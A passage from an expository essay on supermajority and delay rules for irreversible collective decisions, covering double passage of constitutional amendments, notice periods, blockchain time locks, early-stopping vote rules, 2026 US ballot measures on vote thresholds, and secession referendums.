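A deadline that forces a vote today doubles the total gain but leaves B worse off. Ginzburg proves that a minimum delay never raises the total in this model, and that a deadline usually does when the group would otherwise wait. The exception is when A has few members and the project is expensive. A worse project can have a better chance of approval. If the railway cost each region 0.4, A would stop supporting it sooner, B would have to agree sooner, and the regions would build it in 67 cases out of 100 instead of 50.

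Whether waiting helps depends on what the group may learn. From news about the factory, the regions can learn who will benefit from the railway, but not that the railway is a bad idea overall, so the news can only destroy an agreement worth having. Waiting can prevent a mistake when people may learn that a dam is unsafe or that a new constitution does not work. Strulovici (2010) found that groups learn too little when they can learn only by trying the risky option. A minimum delay therefore suits decisions whose overall value is in doubt. If the only doubt is about who will gain or lose, a group may do better to set a deadline and agree on compensation beforehand.

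### Changing who decides

A long enough delay can also mean that different people make the decision. The constitutions of the five Nordic countries all put an election between the proposal of an amendment and its final approval, but their requirements before and after the election differ.

| Country | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, until April 2027 | A majority of votes cast | A majority for the same text |
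| Denmark | A majority | A majority, then a referendum in which yes voters outnumber no voters and make up at least 40% of the electorate |
| Norway | A proposal, but no vote | Two thirds |
| Finland | A majority to hold the proposal over | Two thirds |
| Iceland | A majority, after which parliament dissolves | A majority for the same text |

In Norway, only the next parliament may vote on a proposed amendment. Finland allows an exception if five sixths of those voting declare an amendment urgent. The same parliament can then pass it by a two-thirds majority.

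Double passage reduces the advantage that repeated votes give to an irreversible option. An option with a 20% chance of passing at each vote has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five votes. If it must pass at two votes in a row, the chance over five votes falls to about 13%. Both figures assume that the votes are independent. If the same parties return with the same opinions after an election, the second vote repeats the first and the requirement only delays the decision.

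The election also has to give voters a real say on the amendment. Most people choose a party for its position on taxes or health care, and if all the large parties support an amendment, voters have no easy way to reject it. In Denmark and Iceland, passing an amendment triggers an election, which gives governments a reason to delay amendments until an election is due anyway.

Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills, but the House of Commons can overrule it without an election. Under a 1949 law, the Commons does this by passing a bill in two successive sessions, which takes about a year. From 1911 to 1949 the delay was about two years. The Commons used this power only seven times between 1911 and 2025, most recently to ban hunting with dogs in 2004. The same majority usually votes both times, so the Lords can do little more than make it reconsider. If the Lords block a bill in the last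 year before an election, however, the delay lasts past the election, and voters choose who makes the second decision. The Lords can still veto any bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years, so the Commons cannot use its power to postpone that election.

Ekeli (2009), in *Constitutional Experiments*, proposed letting a minority of at least a third of legislators postpone a bill's final passage until after the next election if they believed it could seriously harm future generations. A simple majority of the new parliament could then pass it. The same minority could instead demand a referendum, held between one and two years later. The minority would first have to present a plausible case that the bill might cause serious harm. The bill's supporters would then have the burden of disproving that case, and a court would settle disputes.

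Ekeli argues that future people cannot vote, and that a delay gives present voters time to consider them. A majority that wants to avoid the delay also has a reason to write bills that the minority can accept. One objection is that opponents would delay any bill they disliked. Ekeli replies that they would have to defend the delay in public by appealing to future people's interests, and that voters would punish obvious abuse. A reviewer raised another objection, that a selfish majority could pass the bill after the election. Ekeli accepts this if people's preferences are fixed, but thinks that information and debate can change them.

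The proposal is weakest where both sides claim to speak for future generations. Ekeli gives the example of nuclear power, which one party might support because it reduces carbon emissions and another might oppose because of its risks. He answers that a delay would leave the debate open, but coal plants would keep running in the meantime. A third of the members could postpone a law to cut emissions as easily as a law to permit drilling. The rule therefore protects future people only when the bill is more dangerous than the status quo.

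Finland had a similar rule for ordinary laws for much of the twentieth century. A third of the members of parliament, 67 out of 200, could postpone a bill until after the next election without having to show that it would harm future generations. This gave governments a reason to form broad coalitions or bargain with the opposition, much as Ekeli would expect, but the opposition could also use the delay for any purpose. Parliament shortened the delay in 1987 and abolished the power in 1992.

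### Time to prepare or leave

People who expect to lose from a decision can use a delay to protect themselves, even if nobody's opinion changes. Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, a member state that wants to leave must give notice. Its membership ends when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, if there is none, two years after the notice, unless the state and all the other members agree to extend the period. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after three extensions and two general elections. Companies and residents used the time to move, apply for permits or change suppliers.

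The notice period also postponed the point at which the choice became hard to undo. In December 2018 the Union's highest court ruled that a state can cancel its notice on its own until it has left. For almost three years, Britain could therefore have decided on its own to stay, but it now needs every member's agreement to return. However, the fixed period weakened Britain's position in the negotiations, because as the two years ran out it faced an abrupt departure unless the other members unanimously gave it more time.

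Notice of withdrawal from a treaty helps other countries only if they can act on it. Most countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. A member that wants to leave must give the other members and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have made leaving necessary. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that only one day remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The three months gave diplomats time to negotiate in 1993, but the treaty did not specify what happens to a suspended notice, and no notice period can undo preparations already made in secret.

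Groups that manage money on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, can use a time lock, which makes their software wait a fixed period before carrying out an approved proposal. MolochDAO, a fund that began in 2019, gives members who did not vote yes seven days after a vote to leave with their share of the money, so people who oppose a grant do not have to help pay for it. Lido, which manages deposits of the digital currency ether, adopted a variable delay in 2025. The delay begins to lengthen if holders of 1% of the deposits lock them up in protest. At 10%, no proposal takes effect until the objectors have had a chance to withdraw.

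For this purpose, the delay has to come after approval. Beanstalk, another digital-currency project, required a one-day wait before an emergency vote but none after it. In April 2022 an attacker made a proposal, waited a day and then borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds. The attacker used this money to obtain more than two thirds of the votes, approve the proposal and carry it out, all in a single transaction. The project lost about $180 million. It had both a supermajority rule and a waiting period, but its members could not know the result of the vote until the attacker had taken the money.

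A right to leave weakens the case for a high threshold, because people who can withdraw do not have to live with an irreversible decision. It works best for money, which a fund can divide among its members. It does little for people whose valley is about to be flooded, or who cannot move to a country with a different constitution. Departures can also harm those who stay. If a fund's assets are hard to sell and members expect others to withdraw, each has a reason to withdraw first, as in a bank run.

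### How long to keep a vote open

A fixed voting period can last longer than necessary. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) worked out when a group can stop voting early. In their model, each person either supports or opposes a proposal and can vote once, at a random time before a deadline. An organiser wants to carry out the wishes of the majority, including people who have not voted, but prefers to decide sooner. The organiser starts without knowing how much support the proposal has and learns from the votes as they come in.

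The best rule is to stop once one side's lead is large enough. How large depends on the number of votes cast and on the time left. The exact rule needs a computer, but Bhatt and colleagues derive a close approximation, which stops the vote when

(d²/s) × N/(N − s) ≥ K × R/(N − V)

Here d is the lead, s is the number of votes cast and N is the number of people entitled to vote. V is the number of votes the organiser expected by that day, R is the number still expected before the deadline, and K is a constant, larger for a more cautious group. The left side measures how strongly the votes favour one option. It grows very large when almost everyone has voted, because too few people remain to overturn the lead. The right side falls to zero at the deadline, when the group has to accept whichever option is ahead.

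Bhatt and colleagues tested the rule on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose users hold binding referendums on spending and software changes. With their figures for Polkadot, which include 496 voters, a 28-day limit and a 2% tolerance for error, the formula gives roughly these required leads:

| Votes cast | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 29 | 17 |
| 150 | 67 | 45 | 26 |
| 300 | 71 | 48 | 28 |
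| 450 | 42 | 28 | 16 |

On day 7, a vote of 47 to 3 is enough to stop waiting, but 35 to 15 is not. The required lead is largest when half the electorate has voted. It shrinks as the deadline approaches, because waiting will bring in fewer votes.

Polkadot's existing rule lets a proposal pass early if it has enough support and turnout, and both requirements fall over the 28 days. A proposal cannot fail before the deadline under that rule, but the new rule can end the vote early with either result. Bhatt and colleagues set the new rule's parameters using the earlier half of the referendums held between 2023 and 2025. They then replayed the votes in the other 466 to see when the new rule would have ended each one.

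| Tolerance for error | Outcomes that differed | Median time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 22.0 days |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20.0 days |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15.0 days |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 days |

With a 2% tolerance, the rule decided the median referendum on day 11, after about 60% of eventual voters had voted. Its decision differed from the result at the deadline in eight of the 466 referendums. Only a rule that always waited until the deadline would have avoided all such errors.

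The 1.7% is the rate at which the early result differs from the majority of accounts at the deadline, not from Polkadot's real decisions. Bhatt and colleagues count each account once, while Polkadot gives more weight to people who hold more of its currency. The two ways of counting disagree in about 17% of referendums. The figure of 496 voters is an assumption based on the highest turnout in the earlier half.

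A replay of old votes cannot show how people would behave under the new rule either. A well-organised side might vote on the first day to close the referendum before its opponents noticed it. Bhatt and colleagues argue that changes in timing do no harm if supporters and opponents change when they vote in the same way, and suggest testing this in a laboratory and then on low-stakes proposals. Another safeguard would be to invite randomly chosen groups to vote in turn, so that neither side could choose to go first.

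The model also assumes that nobody changes their mind, so it leaves out cooling off and learning. A group facing an irreversible choice could still use the rule to shorten the count, and use a time lock to delay carrying out the result so that people can prepare or leave. It would also need to adjust the tolerance, because the rule treats wrongly approving a proposal and wrongly rejecting it as equally bad. If only approval is irreversible, the group should require a larger lead to stop the count with a yes than with a no.

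## What constitutional amendments and secession votes show

Researchers studying constitutions compare countries with different amendment rules, or look for proposals that a majority supported but that fell short of the required threshold. They can't replay a country's votes under a different rule, as Bhatt and colleagues could with hundreds of Polkadot's votes.

### Whether harder rules mean fewer amendments

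The political scientist Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, compared the constitutions of the American states and of 32 countries. He scored the difficulty of each step in a country's amendment procedure and added up the scores. Constitutions with a higher total had fewer amendments per year, and longer constitutions had more, since a detailed text goes out of date faster.

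The table shows some of Lutz's figures.

| Country | Difficulty score | Amendments per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.10 | 0.13 |
| Switzerland | 4.75 | 0.78 |
| Australia | 4.65 | 0.09 |
| Japan | 3.10 | 0 |
| Germany | 1.60 | 2.91 |
| New Zealand | 0.50 | 13.42 |

Countries with harder amendment rules clearly tend to amend their constitutions less often, but there are exceptions. Switzerland amended its constitution six times as often as the United States under a rule that was nearly as hard, and Japan, with an easier rule than either, never amended its constitution.

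Ginsburg and Melton (2015) built on such exceptions in *Does the constitutional amendment rule matter at all?* They found that published measures of amendment difficulty agree poorly with one another and that none predicts the number of amendments well. A better predictor was what they call amendment culture, a country's shared attitudes about how freely people should change the constitution. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

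This measure may reflect the lasting effect of institutions as well as cultural attitudes. A country with many parties or a federal structure under its old constitution usually has them under the new one, and drafters often copy the old amendment rule.

*Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis 2022) reached the opposite conclusion, that democracies with more rigid amendment rules amend their constitutions less. It measured rigidity by the number of bodies that must agree to an amendment and the majority each one needs. It also found that nearly all countries with very hard rules amend rarely, while amendment rates vary widely among countries with easy rules. Hard rules are enough to prevent amendments, but even under easy rules a country will amend only if somebody wants a change.

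That asymmetry partly reconciles the two findings. Habits and the length of the text can explain most of the variation in amendment rates when the rule is easy or moderate, as Ginsburg and Melton found, but they can explain less when it is very hard. A group therefore cannot predict from a two-thirds rule how often it will amend, but it can expect a much harder rule to reduce the number of amendments.

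Fewer amendments do not necessarily mean less constitutional change. In 2014 Japan's government reinterpreted the constitution's clause on war to allow the armed forces to help defend allies, and American courts have changed the meaning of many clauses without any amendment. If a supermajority rule makes amendment so hard that courts and governments make such decisions instead of voters and legislatures, it protects the constitution's wording more than its meaning.

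### Proposals that a threshold stopped

Switzerland has the longest record of votes under a double majority. According to Qvortrup and Trueblood, the Swiss held 413 referendums between 1866 and 2015. Voters or cantons defeated 228 of the proposals. Only nine of these, about 4%, failed because of the double majority; the rest did not win a majority of voters.

The figure understates how much the rule matters where it applies, because many of the 413 votes concerned ordinary laws, which need no majority of cantons. The rule can also decide important issues. In November 2020, 50.7% of voters supported making Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but the proposal failed because most cantons voted no. Six small cantons have half a vote each, which reduces the advantage of small cantons but does not remove it.

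Australia also requires a national majority and a majority of the states. Its voters have approved only eight of 45 proposed amendments since 1901. The double majority, though often blamed, explains little of this record, because 32 of the 37 failed proposals did not win a national majority either. Qvortrup and Trueblood attribute just two of the failures to it, both on holding elections for the two houses of parliament at the same time. The official results show three earlier cases, one in 1937 and two in 1946. The largest national majority to fail was in 1977, when 62% of voters supported a change that won only three of the six states.

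Counts of defeats also omit proposals that supporters dropped or weakened because they expected to lose. Members of the United States Congress have introduced more than 11,000 constitutional amendments, but Congress has sent only 33 to the states, which have ratified 27. The American rule would seem easy to satisfy if one looked only at ratification by the states.

A 60% threshold stops more proposals than a double majority, because it raises the requirement by ten points in every vote, whereas a double majority matters only when support is unevenly spread. Florida has required 60% for constitutional amendments since 2006, and several well-known proposals have received close to 60% of the vote.

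| Year | Proposal in Florida | Share voting yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Medical marijuana | 57.6% | Failed |
| 2016 | Medical marijuana, revised | 71.3% | Passed |
| 2020 | Minimum wage of $15 | 60.8% | Passed |
| 2020 | Primary elections open to all voters | 57.0% | Failed |
| 2024 | Abortion rights | 57.2% | Failed |
| 2024 | Recreational marijuana | 55.9% | Failed |
| 2026 | Larger reserve fund | 59.3% | Failed |

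The marijuana votes of 2014 and 2016 are the best case for the rule. Supporters rewrote their proposal to answer objections, and it passed easily two years later. The 2024 votes were not followed by a second vote on a revised proposal. The abortion proposal also shows that the case for the rule depends heavily on the status quo it protects, which here was a ban on most abortions after six weeks that the legislature had passed by simple majority only the year before.

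The 2026 proposal would have raised the limit on the state's reserve fund from 10% to 25% of its yearly general revenue. Lawmakers would have had to pay in up to $750 million a year, as Venkatasubban (2026) reports in *Amendment 1 fails with less than 60% of the vote*. The governor opposed it because he thought compulsory payments would leave lawmakers too little freedom. A later vote could have lowered the limit again. Florida's 60% rule applies to every amendment, including those that are easy to reverse, so option value can justify blocking only some of them.

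### Which majority may raise the threshold

Florida's 60% rule was itself a constitutional amendment, and it passed with 57.8% of the vote, which would not have been enough under the new rule. Arizona's 60% requirement for ballot measures that raise taxes passed in 2022 with 50.7%. Colorado's 55% requirement for most constitutional amendments, by contrast, passed in 2016 with 55.7%, enough to meet its own standard.

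Letting a bare majority set a higher threshold for later majorities looks unfair, and it is hard to say which majority should have that power. Any rule for changing the rule raises the same question. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) suggest asking instead whether a rule is self-stable, meaning that no other rule could win enough votes under the existing rule to replace it.

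In their model, people differ in how often they expect to want change, and those who seldom want it prefer higher thresholds. Suppose 100 people can choose a simple majority, 60% or two thirds as the threshold. 45 people favour a simple majority, 25 favour 60% and 30 favour two thirds. Between the other two options, each person prefers the one closer to their favourite.

| Rule in force | Votes needed to replace it | Strongest alternative | Votes for the alternative | Self-stable? |
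|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 60% | 55 | No |
| 60% | 60 | Simple majority | 45 | Yes |
| Two thirds | 67 | 60% | 70 | No |

Only the 60% rule lasts in this group. Simple majority would be replaced because changing it takes so few votes, and two thirds would be replaced because a majority large enough to meet even that requirement would vote against it. Barberà and Jackson proved that some groups have no self-stable rule of this kind. But a group can always find a stable arrangement if it uses one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold, as many constitutions do.

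Under a supermajority rule, keeping a provision takes fewer votes than adopting one. If Florida's voters had voted again straight after adopting the 60% rule, and nobody had changed their mind, 42.2% would have voted to repeal it, short of the 60% now needed. The rule would have survived even though it had won less than 60% of the vote itself. If between 40% and 50% of voters favour a 60% rule, whichever rule is already in force will stay. A single vote held when support is unusually high can therefore raise the threshold for a long time, which is the same advantage that repeated votes give to an irreversible option.

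California's legislature tried to close this gap with ACA 13, a proposed amendment that would have required any citizens' initiative raising the vote threshold for other measures to pass by that higher threshold itself. According to Ballotpedia's *California Vote Requirements for Initiatives Requiring Supermajority Votes Amendment (2026)*, an initiative to set a 60% requirement, for example, would have needed 60% of the vote, and the rule would also have covered initiatives on the same ballot as the amendment.

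One of those was an initiative from an anti-tax group, the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association. It would have required a two-thirds vote for local taxes that citizens propose for a specific purpose, and would have cancelled existing property-related taxes that had passed with less. *Legislature Cuts Deal With Vote Threshold Proponents* (Packham, 2026) describes the deal the two sides made in June 2026. The association withdrew its initiative and the legislature withdrew ACA 13. Proposition 43, a two-thirds requirement that applied only to future taxes, replaced both on the ballot. Packham's organisation, which represents local public agencies, had supported ACA 13.

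ACA 13 would have been an uneven safeguard because it covered initiatives but not amendments proposed by the legislature. Proposition 43 came from the legislature, so it could have passed by simple majority even with ACA 13 in force. ACA 13 also would not have made it easier to remove a high threshold that had lost its support.

### The ballot measures of 2026

In 2026 voters in several American states decided whether to raise thresholds. The proposals differed in scope, and brief accounts of the results often omit these differences.

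| Measure | What it would require | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, Measure 1 | 60% of the vote for future constitutional amendments | Rejected |
| South Dakota, Amendment L | 60% of the vote for constitutional amendments | Rejected |
| Utah, Amendment B | 60% of the vote for citizens' initiatives that raise taxes | Rejected |
| California, Proposition 43 | Two thirds of the vote for local special-purpose taxes that citizens propose | Rejected |
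| Missouri, Amendment 4 | A majority in all eight congressional districts for constitutional amendments that citizens propose | Rejected |
| Missouri, Amendment 6 | 80% of both legislative chambers before lawmakers can propose changing or repealing a citizens' initiative | Approved |

North Dakota's measure lost by about 56% to 44%, according to KFGO's *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota’s constitution* (2026). Supporters thought the constitution was too easy to change and worried about wealthy groups from outside the state. Opponents objected that just over 40% of voters could block a change. The measure would probably have had little immediate effect, since most recent amendments had passed with over 60%. But some opponents of abortion supported it to hinder a possible future initiative on abortion rights.

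With this result, whichever rule was already in force would have survived. North Dakota kept its simple majority rule because only 44% voted to replace it. If the 60% rule had already been in force and the same people had voted on repealing it, 56% support would not have been enough.

KFGO calls South Dakota's proposal similar, but Winger's *South Dakota Voters Defeat Ballot Measure That Would have Required 60%* (2026) mentions only constitutional initiatives. The proposal lost by a double-digit margin, according to projections in Sabino's *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* (2026).

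Utah's proposal was narrower, but it would have required 60% for the 2018 initiatives to expand public health insurance and legalise medical marijuana, which both won barely half the vote. Utah voters have passed seven initiatives since 1900, and only two of them won more than 60%. Gehrke (2026) reports in *Controversial Utah constitutional amendment losing big across the state* that early returns showed the proposal losing by 62% to 38%.

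In early September, half of Utah voters supported the amendment and 21% opposed it. By late October, 34% supported it and 56% opposed it. The main opposing group had spent $1.7 million, and the two main supporting groups about $120,000 between them. A September vote would probably have passed the amendment, so timing mattered more than any likely threshold. The polls cannot show whether people had learned what the amendment would do or had simply seen more advertisements against it.

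California's legislature approved Proposition 43 by 35 votes to 1 and 68 votes to 2 in its two chambers (California Secretary of State, *Limits Voters’ Ability to Raise Revenues for Local Government Services*, 2026), but voters rejected it (Yu, *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*, 2026). The state has until 11 December to certify the count (CalMatters, *Live California election results*, 2026). Local taxes for a specific purpose will still need two thirds of the vote if officials propose them and a simple majority if citizens do. This difference goes back to a 2017 ruling by the state's highest court, which applied the two-thirds rule only to taxes that officials put on the ballot. Los Angeles's tax on sales of expensive property has since passed by simple majority.

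Missouri's Amendment 4 would have required citizen-proposed amendments to win a majority in each of the state's eight congressional districts, the strictest rule of its kind in the country according to ABC News' *Missouri proposal would create nation's toughest standard for citizen-led constitutional amendments* (2026). If every district cast the same number of votes, a proposal with 60% in seven districts and 49% in the eighth would fail with 58.6% of the statewide vote, while one with 51% everywhere would pass. Half the voters in one district, about 6% of the state's voters, could block an amendment. The sponsor said he wanted all parts of the state to have a voice, since large majorities in two cities had carried proposals that most other areas rejected. That reason doesn't easily justify the exception for amendments proposed by the legislature, which would still have needed only a statewide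 majority.

Three months later, Missourians approved Amendment 6 by 20 points. Kohler (2026), in *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers*, links the result to legislators' years of attempts to undo measures that voters had passed. If every member votes, lawmakers will now need 131 of 163 representatives and 28 of 34 senators to propose such a change. The protected initiatives include one on abortion rights, which won no more than 53% of the vote.

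Missouri's voters refused a higher threshold for themselves but set a very high one for their representatives, so they did not oppose supermajority rules in general. The campaigns were largely disputes about whether citizens or legislators should make the final decision. Irreversibility was not the main issue, since voters can repeal a tax or amend a constitution again. The campaigns therefore provide little evidence of how voters would regard a threshold for a choice that is truly hard to undo.

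### Votes on leaving

Secession votes are a better test of rules for irreversible choices than constitutional amendments are, because leaving is much harder to reverse than staying. The threshold for secession has ranged from a simple majority to two thirds.

| Vote | Rule for leaving | Share for leaving | Whether the losers accepted the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1995 | Majority of votes cast | 49.4% | They stayed in Canada but kept their goal |
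| Nevis, 1998 | Two thirds of votes cast | 61.8% | Yes |
| Montenegro, 2006 | 55% of votes cast and turnout above half | 55.5% | Serbia did, while opponents in Montenegro at first disputed the count |
| United Kingdom, 2016 | Majority of votes cast | 51.9% | Many did not, until 2020 |
| Alberta, 2026 | Majority of votes cast, to begin a process towards a binding vote | About 25% | Leaders conceded defeat but kept campaigning |

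In Quebec, about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million separated the two sides. The premier, Jacques Parizeau, blamed "money and the ethnic vote" and resigned, but his government did not try to secede. The more lasting dispute was about what would have happened if 51% had voted yes. In 1998 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that Quebec could not leave on its own, but that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. The court did not say how large a clear majority is.

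Canada's Clarity Act of 2000 does not specify what percentage of the vote counts as a clear majority for secession. The House of Commons decides that after a referendum, taking into account the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it considers relevant. Quebec responded with its own law, under which half the votes plus one is enough. If 53% voted to leave, each government could claim that the law supported its position.

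Leaving the required majority open lets the House of Commons take account of a boycott or a badly run vote. But the House would also be judging a result that it had already seen and in which it had a strong interest. Qvortrup and Trueblood cite the debate over the Clarity Act as an example when they warn against arguing about the required majority after a vote.

The constitution of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean federation of two islands, lets Nevis secede if two thirds of its elected assembly and two thirds of those voting in a referendum agree. At least 90 days must pass between the first and second stages of the secession bill, and voters must be able to study a detailed plan for the island's future constitution well before the referendum. In August 1998, 2,427 people voted to leave and 1,498 to stay, which left secession 190 votes short of two thirds. The secession side accepted the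 result despite winning about 62 percent of the vote, and Nevis is still in the federation.

Montenegro's government wanted a simple majority to be enough to leave the union with Serbia, while its opponents wanted a stricter rule. The European Union proposed a threshold of 55% as a compromise and made clear that it would recognise independence only if the vote met it. Independence cleared the threshold by about 2,000 votes. With 54%, Montenegro would have stayed in the union despite a majority for leaving, and there was no agreement on what should happen next. Serbia recognised the new country within weeks. The threshold probably helped, because opponents of independence had helped to shape it and could not easily call it unfair.

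Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, both sides knew that a simple majority would decide, but many of the losers later disputed what the result meant. More than four million people signed a petition for a second referendum because the winning side had less than 60% of the vote on a turnout below 75%. A supporter of leaving had started the petition before the vote, when he expected to lose. Applying a threshold after the vote would have been unfair, and Parliament refused to do it.

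In 2015 Parliament rejected a requirement that leaving the European Union win a majority in each of the United Kingdom's four nations. After Scotland and Northern Ireland voted to remain, opponents of leaving argued in court that the government needed the consent of the two nations' legislatures, which would have added something like a double majority after the vote. In 2017 the British Supreme Court ruled that those legislatures had no veto.

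Qvortrup and Trueblood think that a special majority could have made the British result more authoritative and avoided years of argument, though they do not claim to know what would have happened. A higher threshold would have settled less than they hope, because much of the argument after 2016 was about whether to stay in the European single market and customs union, which the ballot paper did not mention. Even a 60% vote to leave would not have answered that question. A rule like the one in Nevis, which requires a published plan, would have helped.

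In October 2026, Albertans chose between remaining in Canada and beginning a process that would lead to a later, binding referendum on secession. With 89% of the votes counted, about three quarters had chosen to remain, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026), and the premier, Danielle Smith, promised not to hold another referendum on it while in office. ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) reports that separatist leaders said they would continue, and that one called the vote evidence that at least a quarter of Albertans felt their province deserved better treatment.

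Requiring two votes gives people time to reconsider, much as double passage does. It also makes the first vote a less reliable measure of support for leaving, because voting yes carries little risk. Former Alberta premier Jason Kenney estimated that only 6–8% of Albertans wanted independence and that other supporters were sending a message to the federal government. If a first vote passed narrowly, it would be hard to know how much of the majority was protest.

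A 1998 agreement allowed New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, to hold up to three votes on independence, a limit meant to settle the question. Support for independence was 43.3% in 2018 and 46.7% in 2020. Independence supporters boycotted the third vote, in December 2021, because France refused to postpone it during the pandemic. Turnout was 44%, and only 3.5% of voters chose independence. The independence parties rejected the result, so the third vote did less to settle the question than the first two.

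If every vote in the table had required 55%, Britain would have stayed in the European Union, Nevis would have left its federation, and the other results would have been the same. The cases are too few and differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a threshold. But they are some evidence that people can accept a result in which the majority loses, and they suggest that a threshold works better when both sides have agreed to it before the vote.

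### The dispute over quorums

The Venice Commission has a different concern about supermajority rules, which is that an approval quorum can create a difficult political situation if a proposal wins a majority of the votes cast but too few to meet the quorum. Qvortrup and Trueblood, who discuss the 2018 text of the Commission's guidelines, reply that such situations are manageable, and cite the small number of Swiss and Australian proposals that failed because of the double-majority rule. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, and it does not concern quorums.

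Evidence from Denmark and Scotland is more direct and partly supports the Commission. In 1939, 92% of Danish voters approved a new constitution, but it failed because they made up 44.5% of the electorate and the rule required 45%. The next attempt, fourteen years later, passed with the support of 45.8% of the electorate, and the new constitution lowered the requirement to 40%. In 1979, 51.6% of Scottish voters supported a Scottish assembly, but they made up only 33% of the electorate. The law required 40%, so the assembly was not created. The result remained a grievance until a second referendum in 1997, which had no such threshold and in which 74% voted in favour.

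Neither failure led to a breakdown, so Qvortrup and Trueblood are right that countries can manage them. But their claim that turnout requirements sacrifice nothing of value is too strong. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law counts only if more than half of eligible voters take part, so opponents often urge people to stay at home. Church leaders did this in 2005 before a vote on fertility treatment, and turnout was 26%. When opponents stay at home, no one can tell them apart from people who do not care, and those who vote reveal which side they are on.

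Qvortrup and Trueblood give boycotts as a reason to take abstention seriously, citing Crimea in 2014 and Northern Ireland in 1973, when almost 99% of the nationalist community boycotted a vote on leaving the United Kingdom. A turnout quorum would not have dealt with either boycott. Turnout in Northern Ireland was about 59%, above the usual requirement of half, because unionists were a majority and voted in large numbers. In Crimea, Russian forces controlled the territory and the authorities reported a turnout of 83%. Requiring majorities in both communities would have suited Northern Ireland better, and Qvortrup and Trueblood recommend such requirements for deeply divided societies.

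Their broader argument is that equality can require a special majority. Critics say that such a rule gives the votes on one side more weight, and Qvortrup and Trueblood note that American courts once struck down special majority requirements for this reason. In 1971, however, the United States Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's 60% requirement for local borrowing and certain taxes because the rule did not single out any particular group. Like Guggenberger and Offe, Qvortrup and Trueblood stress that losers need a later chance to win, which a referendum seldom offers. A referendum also allows no compromise between yes and no. They think it contradictory to want a referendum's result to last but require only a bare majority.

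The argument is persuasive for secession but weaker for constitutional amendments in places such as North Dakota, where voters can repeal an amendment at the next vote. It is also a better argument for requiring a higher share of the votes cast than for a turnout quorum. The Commission advises against both turnout and approval quorums, but an approval quorum does less damage because opponents cannot defeat a change by staying at home. An approval quorum still depends on an accurate register, since every registered voter who has died or moved away counts as a vote against the change.

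The Commission has not applied its advice rigidly. When Montenegro was preparing its referendum in 2005, the Commission urged the government and the opposition to negotiate the majority required for independence, and the 55% rule followed a few months later.

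## How the rules favour the status quo, and who decides when they apply

Montenegro's 55% rule favoured staying in the union with Serbia, and every ordinary supermajority rule likewise favours the status quo. The effect of this bias depends on how widely voters disagree, and whether it is justified depends on what the status quo is.

### Whose vote decides

Suppose 100 people vote on a town's yearly budget for flood defences. One wants to spend 1 million, another 2 million, and so on up to 100 million. Given two budgets, each person prefers the one closer to their own figure.

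The 100 voters can be ranked from the one who wants to spend most to the one who wants to spend least. Under simple majority, a small increase passes only if the 51st voter supports it, and that voter wants to spend 50 million. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs the support of the 67th voter, who wants to spend only 34 million. For a cut, the count starts from the voter who wants to spend least.

| Rule | Votes needed | Budget wanted by the person who decides on an increase | Budget wanted by the person who decides on a cut | Budgets that cannot change |
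|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 million | 51 million | 50 to 51 million |
| 60% | 60 | 41 million | 60 million | 41 to 60 million |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 million | 67 million | 34 to 67 million |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 million | 100 million | 1 to 100 million |

Under the two-thirds rule, a budget that starts at 35 million stays there even though 65 people want to spend more, and one that starts at 66 million stays there even though 65 want to spend less. The same voters with the same opinions can therefore end up with either budget, depending only on the starting budget.

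The bias is smaller when people agree more. If everyone wanted between 45 and 55 million, no rule in the table could protect a budget outside that range, because all 100 people would vote to change it.

### Whether the status quo could pass

The political philosopher Barry objected in 1965 that the status quo could not win the required majority either. In one example, only 35 people would vote to keep a budget of 35 million when the alternative is 36 million. Barry concluded that a simple majority should decide unless there is a prior reason to favour one side. The political scientist Rae added in 1975 that a group with a unanimity rule could refuse both to change a policy and to keep it. One of the two will happen anyway, so postponing the decision is itself a choice between them. Rae's example was a legislature that postpones a vote on whether abortion is legal, when a pregnant woman cannot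 wait for the result.

Goodin and List accept this complaint against ordinary supermajority rules, but not against their symmetrical rule, under which keeping a policy takes as large a majority as changing it. The symmetrical rule is hard to apply when neither side reaches the threshold, unless there is a harmless third outcome. For example, Goodin and List suggest that a government could approve a drug with mild effects if it is 90% certain that the drug works, ban it if it is 90% certain that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise let shops sell it without official approval. A vote on secession has no such third outcome, because the region must be either in or out while the question stays open.

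Goodin and List acknowledge that leaving a matter open helps some people and hurts others. In Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, a candidate needed the support of more than half of all registered voters. Turnout was low and many seats stayed empty. This helped the Communists, who had won seats elsewhere.

One proposed remedy is to let a lower level of government decide, much as a lower court's ruling stands when an appeal court splits evenly. This favours a decision-maker rather than a particular outcome. It suits a federation whose members already have different policies, since there is no single status quo to protect. It cannot settle a question the members must answer together, such as whether to dissolve the federation.

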